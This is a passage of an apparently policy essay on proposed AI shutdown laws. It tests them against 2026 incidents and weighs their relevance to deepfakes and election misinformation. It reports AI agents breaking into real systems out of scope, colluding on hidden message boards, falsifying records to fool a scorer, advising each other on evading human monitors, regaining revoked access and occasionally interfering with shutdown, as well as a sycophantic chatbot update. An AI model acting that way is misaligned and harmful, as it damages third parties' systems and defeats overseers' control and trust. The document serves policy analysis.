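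He would also need to show that companies already compete on this kind of safety. Customers can easily compare the price and speed of two models, but they can't easily find out how quickly each company could stop a runaway agent. Anthropic's decision to drop its pledge to pause development suggests that competition can weaken safety commitments as well as strengthen them. A company that already did more than the law would require, to avoid lawsuits or reassure customers, would still have those reasons after the law passed, unless courts treated compliance as a complete defence.

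Whether a shutdown rule is premature or harmful depends largely on how it is drafted. A rule that specified one piece of equipment would soon be obsolete, and companies might keep the equipment only to satisfy inspectors. SB 1047 let developers write their own safety plans and held them to a standard of reasonable care, which can rise as the industry's practices improve. Lieu's bill requires the Secretary to revisit the rule every year. The verification that California's 2026 report recommends could even encourage competition if inspectors published how each company performed, because customers could then compare them.

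*Reason* points to another danger, citing a 2010 proposal for an internet kill switch that failed partly because central control over the internet might threaten speech and create a single point of failure. A control that can stop everything also attracts attackers, even if officials never abuse it. Neither Kennedy's bill nor Lieu's would give the federal government a switch of its own. Under Lieu's bill, the Secretary would order a shutdown and the company's staff would carry it out, so someone who broke into the department could not directly switch off every model in the country. A hacker or a disgruntled employee could still misuse the controls inside one company, so any law that requires such controls should also require companies to protect them.

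### Should Congress study the question first?

One argument that regulation is premature is that the science isn't ready. Lofgren criticised SB 1047 for "premature requirements" based on an underdeveloped science of AI safety. Researchers at Caltech similarly said it was virtually impossible to guarantee that no use of a model would ever cause a catastrophe. Brookings points out that the bill never asked for such a guarantee. The version the researchers criticised required "reasonable assurance", explicitly not full certainty, and the final version required only reasonable care. But the researchers were right that nobody could reliably discover all of a large model's capabilities.

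That uncertainty matters much less for a shutdown capability than for safety testing. Engineers don't need a theory of how a model thinks to cut off its servers, and a company that can't predict its model's behaviour has more reason to want an off switch. The uncertainty matters again when an official has to decide whether the conditions for an order have been met. Lieu's bill would let the Secretary act if a model had concealed an "intention" from a monitoring system. Experts may disagree about whether a model has intentions at all, let alone whether it hid one. Lawmakers could reasonably require the capability now and wait for better evidence before letting officials base orders on such findings.

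Paul's complaint was more about procedure. The day after he blocked Kennedy's bill, he told reporters it would be "crazy" to regulate "an entire industry" in a single day on the Senate floor. He wanted Congress to hear from people in the industry and debate how to regulate it, according to Fox News' *Rand Paul clashes with fellow Republican over AI ‘kill switch’* (2026). Paul had a point, because Kennedy had asked for unanimous consent, which lets the Senate skip the usual debate. A hearing might have produced thresholds that would have answered Paul's question about doctors.

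Kennedy thought that waiting for hearings would mean getting no law, so he rejected Paul's proposal for a study committee. He was pessimistic partly because of his own party, telling Fox News there was "no appetite" in it to do anything. On the morning of Kennedy's request, Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* that he saw a company-controlled switch as the only measure that could pass in the near term. Recent history supports him. Fox News reported that Chuck Schumer, then Senate majority leader, had met technology executives three years earlier to plan an approach to AI, and that Congress had since passed no guardrails on its development.

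In a related complaint, *Reason* called Lieu's bill a knee-jerk reaction to a single incident, the Hugging Face break-in. Lieu's draft predates the news of the break-in, but that doesn't mean Congress has examined the draft. The bill would also give the Secretary only 90 days to write a binding rule.

California has studied the question twice. After his veto, Newsom turned to a group of experts, with Li in a leading role, and their report didn't mention a kill switch. In 2026 he asked a state agency, which recommended one within about two months. Paul's committee might or might not have recommended one, depending on what the Senate asked it and when it had to answer. If Paul had offered a deadline and a guaranteed vote on the committee's proposals, Kennedy would have had a much weaker reason to refuse.

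The November elections have also weakened the argument that Congress must act immediately or never. Kennedy made that argument when Republicans controlled the Senate and, he said, did not want to regulate AI. Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027, so supporters could hold hearings in the spring and have a better chance of a vote afterwards. They would still need President Trump's signature or two-thirds of each chamber, and waiting a few months would leave developers without a legal duty during that time.

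## Are the risks still speculative?

AI agents have already taken unauthorised actions on real systems. In 2024 Zoe Lofgren could still object that the dangers SB 1047 was meant to address were hypothetical. By the end of July 2026, two leading developers had reported that their agents had broken into other organisations' computers without anyone at either company intending it.

However, lawmakers wrote the shutdown bills with worse events in mind, including damage on the scale the bills name, such as ten deaths or $100 million in losses, and a model that its own developer can't stop. The break-ins of 2026 are not examples of either, and people disagree about how much more likely the break-ins make such events seem.

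### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software. The test, called ExploitGym, ran on isolated virtual computers that were not supposed to have open internet access. OpenAI had switched off some of the models' usual safeguards to measure their full ability. OpenAI (2026) disclosed the incident on 21 July and named GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers could already use, and a more capable model it had not released. A week later it said the unreleased model was a research prototype it had never planned to sell.

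Many of the test's tasks were impossible, which encouraged the agents to look for ways to cheat. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, examined the agents' records at OpenAI's offices. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had set up a shared message board. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, mainly to find clues about how the test's automatic scorer worked.

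The agents believed the scorer would check whether they had solved each task in the intended way, but OpenAI's version did not. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents' efforts did not improve their scores.

In its technical report of 26 August, OpenAI says the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. In under 13 hours, they went from running code on one server to having administrator-level access across several groups of servers. Hugging Face's reconstruction, quoted by Schneier (2026) in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, recovered about 17,600 actions taken between 9 and 13 July.

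This evidence doesn't depend on OpenAI's word. On 16 July, before the company knew whose model was responsible, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described an attack by autonomous agents. Hugging Face found the intrusion in its own records and had no OpenAI product to promote, so its account is less open to the charge, made by critics such as Timnit Gebru, that AI companies exaggerate their systems' powers as marketing.

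The evidence about the agents' reasoning is weaker. The outside investigators spent six days at OpenAI, which chose the period they could study and could remove non-public information from their report. They had too many records to read, so they relied heavily on an AI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to analyse them. That model had taken part in the attack, and the investigators warned that it made mistakes and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was studying. They couldn't question the research prototype at all.

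### Anthropic's three cases and a German wiki

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own test runs for similar behaviour. It found six runs in which its Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations (*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026). The models were supposed to attack fictional companies inside a simulation. Anthropic had told them they had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular.

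The three models behaved differently when they met signs that their targets were real:

- Opus 4.7 recognised that it had reached a real company but continued its attack, and obtained credentials and access to a database with several hundred rows of data.
- Mythos 5 suspected that it was on the real internet but reasoned itself out of the idea. It published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems in about an hour, before the package registry's own security removed it.
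- An internal research model concluded that its target was real and stopped without anyone telling it to.

Anthropic took some encouragement from the last case because that model was the newest, but acknowledged that three unrelated incidents are not a controlled comparison. The models had different tasks, so the newest one may simply have had clearer evidence.

In a third report, Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's agents had used DseWiki, a largely dormant German programming wiki, as a private message board for about two months without breaking into the site. Independent researchers called the Nightingale collective traced more than 15,000 edits to AI agents, which were exchanging advice on cheating, hacking and avoiding human monitors. Moderators began deleting the pages in June, and one agent posted a workaround for the others. About half the accounts had names that referred to OpenAI.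 The names alone are weak evidence of a link to the company, since anyone can choose an account name, but the pattern resembles what OpenAI found on its own systems.

### Noticing took longer than stopping

OpenAI's technical report also describes an earlier incident, in which agents took over a service that supplied software packages to the company's test computers. The table compares it with the break-ins at Hugging Face and at the three organisations in Anthropic's report.

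| Incident | When it happened | When the developer noticed | When the developer acted | When the public heard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents take over an internal service | 26 June to 4 July | Alert on 27 June; takeover recognised on 5 July | Took the service offline on 5 July | August |
| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face | 11 to 13 July | Alert on 19 July; link to Hugging Face found on 20 July | Began halting tests on 19 July and blocked them on 20 July | 16 July from Hugging Face, 21 July from OpenAI |
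| Claude models break into three organisations | From April | 23 and 24 July | Halted all cyber tests on 23 July | 30 July |

In the last two cases, the developer acted within about a day of noticing a problem. But OpenAI didn't notice until eight days after the first break-in at Hugging Face, and Anthropic didn't notice until at least twelve weeks after its earliest case. Anthropic's test runs had presumably ended long before anyone read the records, so halting its tests came too late to interrupt those attacks, though it could prevent a repeat.

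Hugging Face noticed the break-in before OpenAI did. On 17 July, the day after the disclosure, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether it had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI didn't yet know that its own agents were responsible.

By then the attack had ended, though OpenAI had done nothing to stop it. Wijk and colleagues found that activity against Hugging Face had dropped sharply by the morning of 12 July, partly because many of the agents, including all the central coordinators the investigators identified, had reached the end of their test runs. Hugging Face closed the security holes and removed the agents' access. OpenAI's shutdown of the tests a week later came too late to stop this attack, but it prevented further ones, including attacks on OpenAI's own network.

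The earlier incident shows a different kind of delay. On 27 June a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity, and staff traced it to an ExploitGym test whose agents were using a message board. They had the information and could have stopped the test, but the on-call team advised that they didn't need to. The agents continued until they overloaded the service on 4 July. OpenAI restarted its cyber tests on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet the next day.

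In late May, one of OpenAI's teams had also seen agents using a message board and reaching the internet. The leaders who handled the July problem didn't understand its significance. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded that the company had missed several warnings and failed to act on them. OpenAI acknowledged that some early signs could have led to a faster response.

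This supports requiring written shutdown conditions more than it supports requiring a switch. A rule that staff must halt any test in which agents contact each other without permission would have applied on 27 June. It might not have prevented the break-in, because OpenAI could have fixed the immediate fault and restarted the tests, as it later did. But the company would have had to look at the message board before continuing.

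Finding every copy of the model also took time. OpenAI had reported all the prototype family's workloads shut down by 23 July, and it stopped training and running the prototype and its derivatives on 25 July. It then found another little-used version from the same family and shut that down on 29 July, nine days after it had linked its agents to the attack.

### Did the agents only do what they were told?

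Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute doubts that the Hugging Face case shows a system out of control. About a week after OpenAI's disclosure, he told Reason that this was "a system that was directed to do something, and then did it". OpenAI had asked its models to find weaknesses in software, and they found some. On this reading, the company failed to contain a dangerous test properly, which is a familiar kind of engineering failure.

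Some of the evidence supports him. OpenAI said the models were "hyperfocused" on the test, and neither its account nor the outside investigation describes the agents seeking money or power for its own sake. Anthropic saw no sign in its cases of a model pursuing a goal of its own, and considered the cases closer to operational failures than to training failures. Anthropic has an interest in that conclusion, but its instructions had misled the models.

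In the Hugging Face case, though, "directed" overstates how closely the agents followed their instructions. Wijk and colleagues found that each agent was instructed to use one specific weakness in its target and warned that other approaches would fail. The agents discussed this restriction at length and tried to get around it. Their written reasoning also shows that they recognised the attack on Hugging Face as out of scope, and one agent called it "arguably unauthorized" but carried on.

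Thierer spoke a month before these findings appeared, so he can't have taken them into account. A better version of his view would be that the agents kept the aim OpenAI gave them, to pass the test, but ignored the limits on how to pursue it. People who fear a loss of control would accept that description. Their concern doesn't depend on malice, since an agent that breaks rules to finish an ordinary task can do the same damage as one that intends harm.

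The sceptics' point about the setting is stronger. OpenAI ran the models without the safeguards in its customers' versions, and it says those safeguards would have identified the behaviour as unsafe. Anthropic makes a similar claim. If they are right, the incidents are better evidence of the risks of testing models than of the risks of selling them. However, nobody tested either claim by repeating the incidents with the safeguards on. Developers will also continue to test dangerous abilities with safeguards off, because that is how they find out what a model can do.

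### Would the AI Kill Switch Act have applied?

Congressman Ted Lieu's bill was not law in July 2026, but the Hugging Face case is a useful test of its wording. An emergency order under the bill would have required a covered company, a covered technology and a covered incident, and the published draft leaves room for argument about all three.

The bill's sales test and its test of the previous year's revenue both refer to "such technology". If the phrase means a particular model, the research prototype would not make OpenAI a covered company, because it was never on sale. A commercial model released in 2026 wouldn't either, because it would have earned nothing in 2025. Lieu can't want that reading, since the law would then not apply to new models in their first year.

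If "such technology" instead means a company's large AI systems in general, OpenAI is covered because of its commercial products. The prototype would then probably be covered too, since coverage depends only on the cost of the computing used to develop a technology, and OpenAI says the prototype was comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol. But the draft doesn't specify how to count the cost of a version built from an earlier model, so a company could argue that only the additional training should count.

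The exemption for non-commercial use is also badly worded. Read literally, it exempts any entity that operates "a covered technology" for non-commercial use only. A lawyer might claim that one research prototype therefore exempts the whole company. A court would be unlikely to agree, but a few extra words in the bill would rule out that reading.

The biggest obstacle to applying the draft bill to ExploitGym is its exclusion of structured tests, since ExploitGym was plainly one. The government could argue that the test did not extend beyond the isolated environment, because Hugging Face had never agreed to take part. But the bill requires a controlled environment only for red-teaming, so OpenAI's lawyers could answer that "other structured testing" includes a test whose environment had failed. The bill could settle the matter by stating that the exclusion ends when a model affects a system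 outside the test.

The exclusion doesn't mention training, which is a separate activity. In May, agents in OpenAI's training runs had already reached the internet without permission. The bill might therefore apply more clearly to those events than to the break-in at Hugging Face, which did much more harm.

The incident appears to fall far short of the bill's $100 million damage threshold. Nobody reported a death, and Hugging Face's disclosure gives no figure for its losses. It describes access to a limited set of internal data and some credentials, with no sign of tampering with the public models. However, the draft bill doesn't specify whose losses count, and a broad reading might include the cost to OpenAI of delaying some of its most advanced training after the incident.

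The loss-of-control clause has no damage threshold, so it is the government's best route. Whether the agents pursued an unintended goal depends on how one describes the goal. OpenAI intended it if the goal was to pass the test, but not if it was to deceive the scorer or get into Hugging Face. The draft gives no guidance on how to distinguish a goal from the means to it, and Thierer's reading of the incident would make a respectable legal defence.

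The draft's examples would help the government because they include a model that alters operational rules or safety restrictions without permission. OpenAI's agents had given themselves administrator access and changed settings on an internal service. But the clause containing these examples repeats the exclusion for testing, so the government would first have to show that the exclusion didn't apply.

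The bill also covers technology that hides its actions from a "monitoring or shutdown mechanism". Wijk and colleagues estimated that about 7 percent of the agent records they examined contained small falsifications. The agents' stated reason was to fool the automatic scorer, and the investigators found no case of an agent trying to fool people. A scorer that reads an agent's records is arguably a monitoring mechanism, though one could also call it an examiner. The clause on sabotaging a shutdown instruction seems not to apply, because OpenAI's account of its response mentions no agent resisting the order to stop.

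Timing would have been a problem even for a perfectly worded bill. Until 20 July nobody knew which company's model had attacked Hugging Face, so the Secretary of Homeland Security couldn't have known whom to order. Counted from that day, the bill's 15-day reporting period would have run until 4 August. But perhaps the period should have started on 27 June, when staff first looked into the suspicious activity, which would have made the report due on 12 July, in the middle of the attack. The draft starts the period when a company "becomes aware of a covered incident", which could mean when it knows the facts or when it recognises that they amount to a covered incident.

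Thierer told *Reason* it was "very unlikely" that the government could use such a law immediately against a cyber intrusion. The timeline supports that claim. An order on 21 July could still have made OpenAI preserve its records and look harder for remaining copies of the model, but OpenAI was already doing both.

### From a break-in to a catastrophe

Agents have broken into more real systems than those of Hugging Face and the three organisations in Anthropic's report. According to OpenAI's technical report, its agents also broke into a customer's application on Modal, a cloud computing service, and used publicly exposed credentials to get into accounts elsewhere. There may be other cases that nobody has found, since the two victims Anthropic reached hadn't noticed the break-ins.

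The incidents don't show how often a break-in would lead to a disaster. Suppose four serious break-ins happen each year. If one in a hundred caused $1 billion of damage, the yearly chance of such a disaster would be about 4 percent. If one in a thousand did, it would be about 0.4 percent. In the earlier example, a shutdown capability cost $5 million a year and prevented half the damage, so requiring it broke even at a 1 percent yearly chance of disaster. Both guesses fit the evidence, but the requirement would be worth its cost only under the first.

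The assumption that a shutdown capability would prevent half the damage now looks optimistic, at least for a company that can't detect misbehaviour quickly. OpenAI's stop came after the attack on Hugging Face had ended, so it prevented almost none of that damage. If the capability prevented only 5 percent of a $1 billion loss, the break-even probability would rise from 1 percent to 10 percent. Better monitoring would lower it again, which is a reason to require monitoring along with the shutdown capability.

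Some people think the damage was small mainly because the agents' goal was so limited. The agents had administrator access at a company whose software and models many other businesses use, but they were looking for clues about a test. Agents with the same access and a more destructive goal could have done far more damage. Mythos 5's software package also harmed a security company that the model had not identified, so an agent can harm organizations it hasn't targeted.

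The reply is that access doesn't necessarily lead to serious damage. Criminals and foreign governments have broken into important companies for decades, mostly without causing a catastrophe. With help from its own AI, Hugging Face found the agents within days and repaired its systems. Defenders will have better tools too. These points make a billion-dollar attack less likely than the agents' level of access suggests, but how much less is hard to know because nobody has much experience of attacks by hundreds of cooperating agents.

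### A model that its developer cannot stop

None of these cases involved a developer that tried to stop its model and failed. OpenAI halted its tests soon after the July alert, and Anthropic halted its own on the day it found the first suspicious records. On the German wiki, an agent tried to keep the group's messages going after moderators deleted them. But the moderators controlled the pages and had no access to the machines running the agents.

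Agents did regain abilities that OpenAI had taken away. The company cleared their message board and revoked their credentials at the start of July, and the agents rebuilt the board within days. On 19 July, agents running a different internal model used material that earlier agents had left behind to regain administrator access. But OpenAI had allowed the tests to continue, and getting around a restriction while the developer keeps the agents running is less serious than surviving a decision to switch them off.

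Researchers have found in laboratory tests that some models occasionally interfere with instructions to shut down. They disagree about whether this shows a tendency towards self-preservation or only an attempt to finish a task when the instructions conflict.

The cases of 2026 are also an easy test of a developer's ability to stop a model. OpenAI's prototype was a research tool for a small number of staff and had no customers, so the company lost no sales by shutting it down. The agents also weren't running on copies of the model on someone else's computers. A commercial model used by thousands of businesses, or one that had copied itself elsewhere, would be much harder to stop.

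OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot". One of the outside investigators used the same phrase in a personal essay for the blog Planned Obsolescence, and added that it might be the last one. That goes beyond the evidence, since small incidents could just as well continue for years. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler wrote more cautiously that two disclosures in nine days "do not establish an industry pattern", but do show that the risk is no longer hypothetical.

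How much more evidence a lawmaker should want depends on the risk. Waiting a year or two would probably show whether agents break into more companies and whether the damage grows. But waiting would be a poor way to find out whether a developer can lose the ability to stop its model, because by the first clear case it would be too late for a law requiring that ability.

That argument has limits, because it could justify a precaution against any disaster that has never happened. It is more persuasive when the precaution imposes little burden and related incidents have already occurred, as they now have. It is much weaker support for letting an official shut down a commercial service because a model had an unintended "goal", since even in the best-documented case of 2026 it is debatable what the goal was.

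## Would a shutdown capability help against deepfakes and misinformation?

A developer can suspend the account of someone making sexual deepfakes with the same controls it would use to cut off a runaway agent, so the shutdown capability itself is relevant to present-day harms. But critics are mostly right that the bills are irrelevant to those harms, because lawmakers chose triggers and cost thresholds with catastrophes in mind.

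Congressman Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) has a clause on suspending accounts for a "violation of law" that also covers any "use pattern". A company would therefore need to be able to block a kind of request, such as one to undress the woman in a photo, no matter who made it. But the Secretary of Homeland Security couldn't order a block without finding a covered incident.

Few deepfakes could lead to that finding. The model isn't concealing anything or resisting control, and the harm to victims, however serious, is hard to count as ten deaths or $100 million in damage. A model that makes fake nude images of real people against its developer's rules is carrying out the user's goal, though an official might argue that it is pursuing an unintended goal, which the bill treats as a loss of control.

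### What xAI switched off

Grok is the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, which also owns the social network X. X users can send requests to Grok's account, which posts the results publicly. On 31 December 2025, Musk shared a picture Grok had made of him in a bikini, and users began asking for similar pictures of other people, many of them women who had not consented. *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reported that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in the next nine days, compared with 311,762 in the nine days before.

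Estimates of how many were sexual differ. The journalists used two AI models to sort 525,000 of the images, checked a selection by hand, and concluded that at least 1.8 million of the total were sexualized images of women, or 200,000 a day. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, took a random sample of 20,000 images and estimated that more than 3 million of the total were sexualized, including about 23,000 of children, extrapolated from 101 in the sample. The group didn't look at users' requests, so its total also includes pictures that Grok made from text alone, as Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* pointed out.

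On 8 January X limited image-making through Grok's account to paying users, which sharply reduced the number of images. But the separate Grok app still made images for free, according to Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026). Over the following days Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok, and investigations began in Britain and California. On 14 January X announced that Grok's account would no longer edit photos to show real people in bikinis or similar clothing, even for paying users. X also said it was blocking users on X from generating such images wherever they were illegal, according to Kapoor's *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok* (2026).

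These graduated measures ended the flood of public images but did much less to stop private ones. Nine journalists in Britain and the United States then tested Grok for Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026). They uploaded clothed photos of themselves and each other, asked for sexualized or humiliating versions, and told Grok that the people shown had not consented. Grok complied in 45 of 55 attempts in mid-January and in 29 of 43 at the end of the month, according to the Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images*. ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama refused the same or nearly the same requests, so xAI could hardly claim that refusing them was technically impossible.

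Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, gave a more favourable account in October 2026. It said the company, by then called SpaceXAI, had restricted the standalone Grok service in January to stop people making images of real people in revealing clothes. The journalists' results suggest that this restriction either came late or worked badly. Ofcom also said it had been unable to investigate images made in the standalone service because of a gap in how British law covers chatbots. Its investigation of X had produced no finding after nine months.

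Legally requiring a shutdown capability would have changed little here. X disabled the feature two weeks after Musk's post, under pressure from several governments, and nothing suggests that it lacked the means to do so on the first day. An official with authority to order graduated measures might have shortened the delay. The Secretary would have struggled to find a covered incident under Lieu's bill, because xAI had deliberately given its image generator a "spicy mode" for adult content (Desmarais, 2026, *Elon Musk’s Grok still being used to generate explicit images*).

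Many of the images may also have been legal in the United States. The federal law against intimate deepfakes could cover nudity and explicit sex acts, which the Reuters journalists neither requested nor received. A bikini picture can humiliate someone without showing either. If the images were legal, even the bill's broad reference to a "violation of law" would not have covered them, unless the requests also broke xAI's terms of service.

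SWGfL, a British online-safety charity, welcomed X's changes but complained that protection still came "after the abuse has already occurred". That is true of any measure taken only after a problem appears. Switching off the generator comes too late for someone whose picture thousands of people have already seen.

### Returning to an earlier version of ChatGPT

In April 2025 OpenAI dealt with a different kind of harm, caused by a change in a model's behaviour. An update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, made it flatter users, confirm their doubts, fuel their anger and urge them to act on impulse. OpenAI worried about the effect on people's mental health and on those who relied on the chatbot emotionally.

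According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday staff could see that the model was misbehaving. Late that night they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with each conversation, and this quickly reduced the problem. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because they wanted to keep the service stable. Free users had the old version by 29 April and paying users were due to get it later that day, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025).

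OpenAI removed the fault about two days after recognising it, and ChatGPT stayed online throughout. No law required OpenAI to do this. A company that had deleted the earlier version, or had never practised switching between versions, would presumably have taken longer. A shutdown law could usefully require companies to keep earlier versions and practise switching to them.

OpenAI could have avoided the episode by paying more attention before the release. Some of its expert testers had felt that the model was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for flattery, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Harms that users enjoy are especially hard to detect from their feedback. The flattery probably arose partly because OpenAI had begun to use people's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in training, and people tend to approve of answers that agree with them.

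Reverting to an earlier version of a model works when the newer version introduced the fault. It is less useful against deepfakes because the earlier version can often make them too, so the developer has to disable that capability instead.

### An image made at home

Suppose a man wants to make a fake nude of a colleague. He downloads an open-weight image model and runs it on his home computer, which has a good graphics card, using a photo from her social media account. Because the model doesn't run on the developer's servers, the developer can't see how he uses it or cut off his access.

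The shutdown bills probably wouldn't cover the developer anyway, because image models are much cheaper to train than the largest language models. Emad Mostaque, who then ran Stability AI, said in 2022 that training the original Stable Diffusion, a popular open-weight image model, had cost about $600,000 in computing. The threshold in Lieu's bill is more than 150 times higher. Governor Newsom's objection that SB 1047 ignored small models is therefore much stronger for deepfakes than for rogue agents.

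Websites that distribute models can make it a little harder for the man to create the picture. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports that CivitAI, a site long associated with such images, changed its policies as federal legislation approached in 2025. But until he shares the picture, he may be the only person who knows about it, and no regulator or company is likely to stop him. Once he posts it, the law can address it regardless of how he made it.

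### Removing images after someone posts them

The TAKE IT DOWN Act, which President Trump signed on 19 May 2025, makes it a federal crime to publish intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, including images made with AI. It also requires platforms to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request from the victim and make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies. Platforms had a year to prepare, so the removal duty began in May 2026.

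The early signs were discouraging. A week after the House of Representatives passed the bill, MrDeepfakes, one of the largest sites for sexual deepfakes, closed because a service provider had dropped it. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro studied what happened on three other sites. They estimated how many deepfake posts to expect on each site after the vote, using a weighted average of its other pornographic sections that had followed the same trend as its deepfake section before the vote.

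All three sites had more posts than expected. The excess averaged 737 posts a week in the deepfake section of one site, 103 in the AI section of another, and about 3,300 on a board of the forum 4chan where people ask strangers to make or find sexual images. Of the 1,000 opening posts the researchers read from that board, 86 percent were requests for sexual fakes. Most targets were private individuals, whom users often described as wives, girlfriends, classmates or coworkers.

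Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro conclude that the law and the closure moved the activity elsewhere without reducing it. However, their method can't separate the effects of the two events, and on one site the increase began in March, before the House voted. 4chan was also offline for part of April. More importantly, although they found no sign that the three sites were taking images down, their data end in September 2025, eight months before federal law required platforms to remove images on request. The study is good evidence that announcing a criminal penalty didn't deter these users, but it doesn't test whether the 48-hour rule works.

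Even a well-run removal system depends on the victim first discovering the image. She may then have to ask several sites to remove it, and a site that already ignores the law may ignore her too. Britain is trying to make platforms do more of the work. In September 2026, Ofcom (2026) warned technology companies that they had only weeks left to introduce measures to stop illegal intimate images and deepfakes from spreading.

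### Europe bans the tools

The European Union's AI Act goes further. Since 2 December 2026, it has prohibited companies from selling or providing AI systems that make child sexual abuse material, or realistic sexual or intimate images of an identifiable person without that person's consent. According to the Journal's *EU ban on AI apps that can generate fake nude images*, a provider can still offer a system that has adequate technical safeguards against such images. A general image generator can therefore stay on the market if its developer disables that capability, and officials can enforce the rule without waiting for a disaster.

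A company that breaks the ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7 percent of its worldwide turnover. National authorities share enforcement with the EU's AI Office, and victims can complain to them or go directly to court, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). On the ban's first day, the European Commission asked Apple, Google and Meta how they were preventing the spread of undressing apps.

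On that day nine of the ten most popular undressing websites were still available in the EU. The tenth, a site under Estonian law, appeared to have gone. The ten sites had received more than 38 million visits worldwide in October, over six million of them from the EU, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). A single day is too short to judge the ban, but enforcement will be slow in some countries. UA.News' *EU ban on sexualized deepfakes takes effect* reported that Austria, Belgium and Croatia had not yet appointed the regulators that the AI Act requires, and that eleven other countries had only temporary ones.

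The ban may not cover the man with the home computer. The Journal says it applies to users as well as providers. But the amended text, reproduced in the law firm Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), exempts individuals from users' obligations when they use AI for a purely personal, non-professional activity. He could claim that exemption at least until he published the image, when other criminal laws might apply. The Commission is taking comments on its draft guidelines on how the ban works until 8 January 2027, so it could still clarify this.

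The *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) by the digital-rights group EDRi objects instead to the process, arguing that lawmakers rushed the bans and should have used the AI Act's existing procedure for updating its list of prohibited uses. Critics of the American shutdown bills also complain of haste, but EDRi's complaint concerns a law about a harm with millions of documented examples.

### Why California's election laws failed in court

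In September 2024 Newsom signed two bills against deceptive election content, but both later failed in court. AB 2655 required large platforms to remove or label certain fake material around an election. AB 2839 banned distributing such material and allowed lawsuits by candidates, election officials and people who had received it. Christopher Kohls, who had made a parody advertisement that imitated Kamala Harris's voice, challenged the laws. X and the satirical website The Babylon Bee also sued.

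Federal judge John Mendez struck down both laws in August 2025, in *Kohls v. Bonta*. He found that AB 2655 conflicted with Section 230, a 1996 federal law that generally prevents states from holding platforms responsible for what their users post. He ruled that AB 2839 violated the First Amendment because it restricted political speech based on its content and wasn't narrow enough to justify doing so. AB 2839 allowed parody only with a label. When Mendez blocked most of the law in 2024, he noted that a label of the required size would have filled the screen in Kohls's video.

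Congress could amend Section 230 to avoid the conflict, but the First Amendment would still apply. A federal order to suspend accounts for making political deepfakes would face the same objection as AB 2839. Many political lies are legal in the United States, and in *United States v. Alvarez* (2012) the Supreme Court refused to treat falsehood alone as a reason to remove constitutional protection. The phrase "violation of law" in Lieu's bill therefore covers relatively little misinformation.

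The bill's reference to terms of service covers more, since a company can forbid lies that the government can't. That could become a problem if officials flagged political accounts for a company to suspend. The company wouldn't have to comply, but it might if its business depended on those officials' goodwill.

Laws on intimate images are easier to defend, because they protect an identifiable person's privacy and don't require a judge to decide what is true in politics. The highest courts of Illinois, Minnesota and Vermont have upheld laws against sharing real intimate images without consent. Deepfakes raise somewhat different questions because the body in the picture isn't the victim's, but the harm is similar.

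### How much does AI misinformation change votes?

A sexual deepfake hurts its victim even if everyone who sees it knows it is fake, whereas political misinformation does most of its damage by persuading people.

AI can change opinions in experiments. In a December 2025 *Nature* study, Hause Lin and colleagues had Americans talk to a chatbot that argued for one of the 2024 presidential candidates. A chatbot supporting Harris moved likely Trump voters about 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and one supporting Trump moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points towards him. In similar experiments before elections in Canada and Poland, the shift was about ten points. The chatbots persuaded people mainly with facts and evidence, though some of their claims were false.

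Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues reported in *Science* the same month on experiments with almost 77,000 people, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Methods that made a model more persuasive also tended to make it less accurate, so a campaign that cared only about winning would have a reason to accept the errors.

But these participants had agreed to talk with a chatbot for several minutes. A voter scrolling past a fake video gives it far less attention, and may also see opponents' messages and corrections. The experiments measured attitudes and stated preferences, which don't translate directly into votes. Their results are better evidence of what a large campaign of personal conversations could do than of what deepfakes have done so far.

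Evidence from real elections is less alarming. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined 78 uses of AI in elections around the world in 2024 and found that half were not meant to deceive. They argued that the people behind the deceptive uses could have made similar material cheaply without AI. Their sample came from cases that journalists had noticed, so it would have missed covert operations. Nobody has shown that AI-made misinformation decided a national election, but this would be very hard to show even if it had happened, because researchers can't rerun an election without the misinformation.

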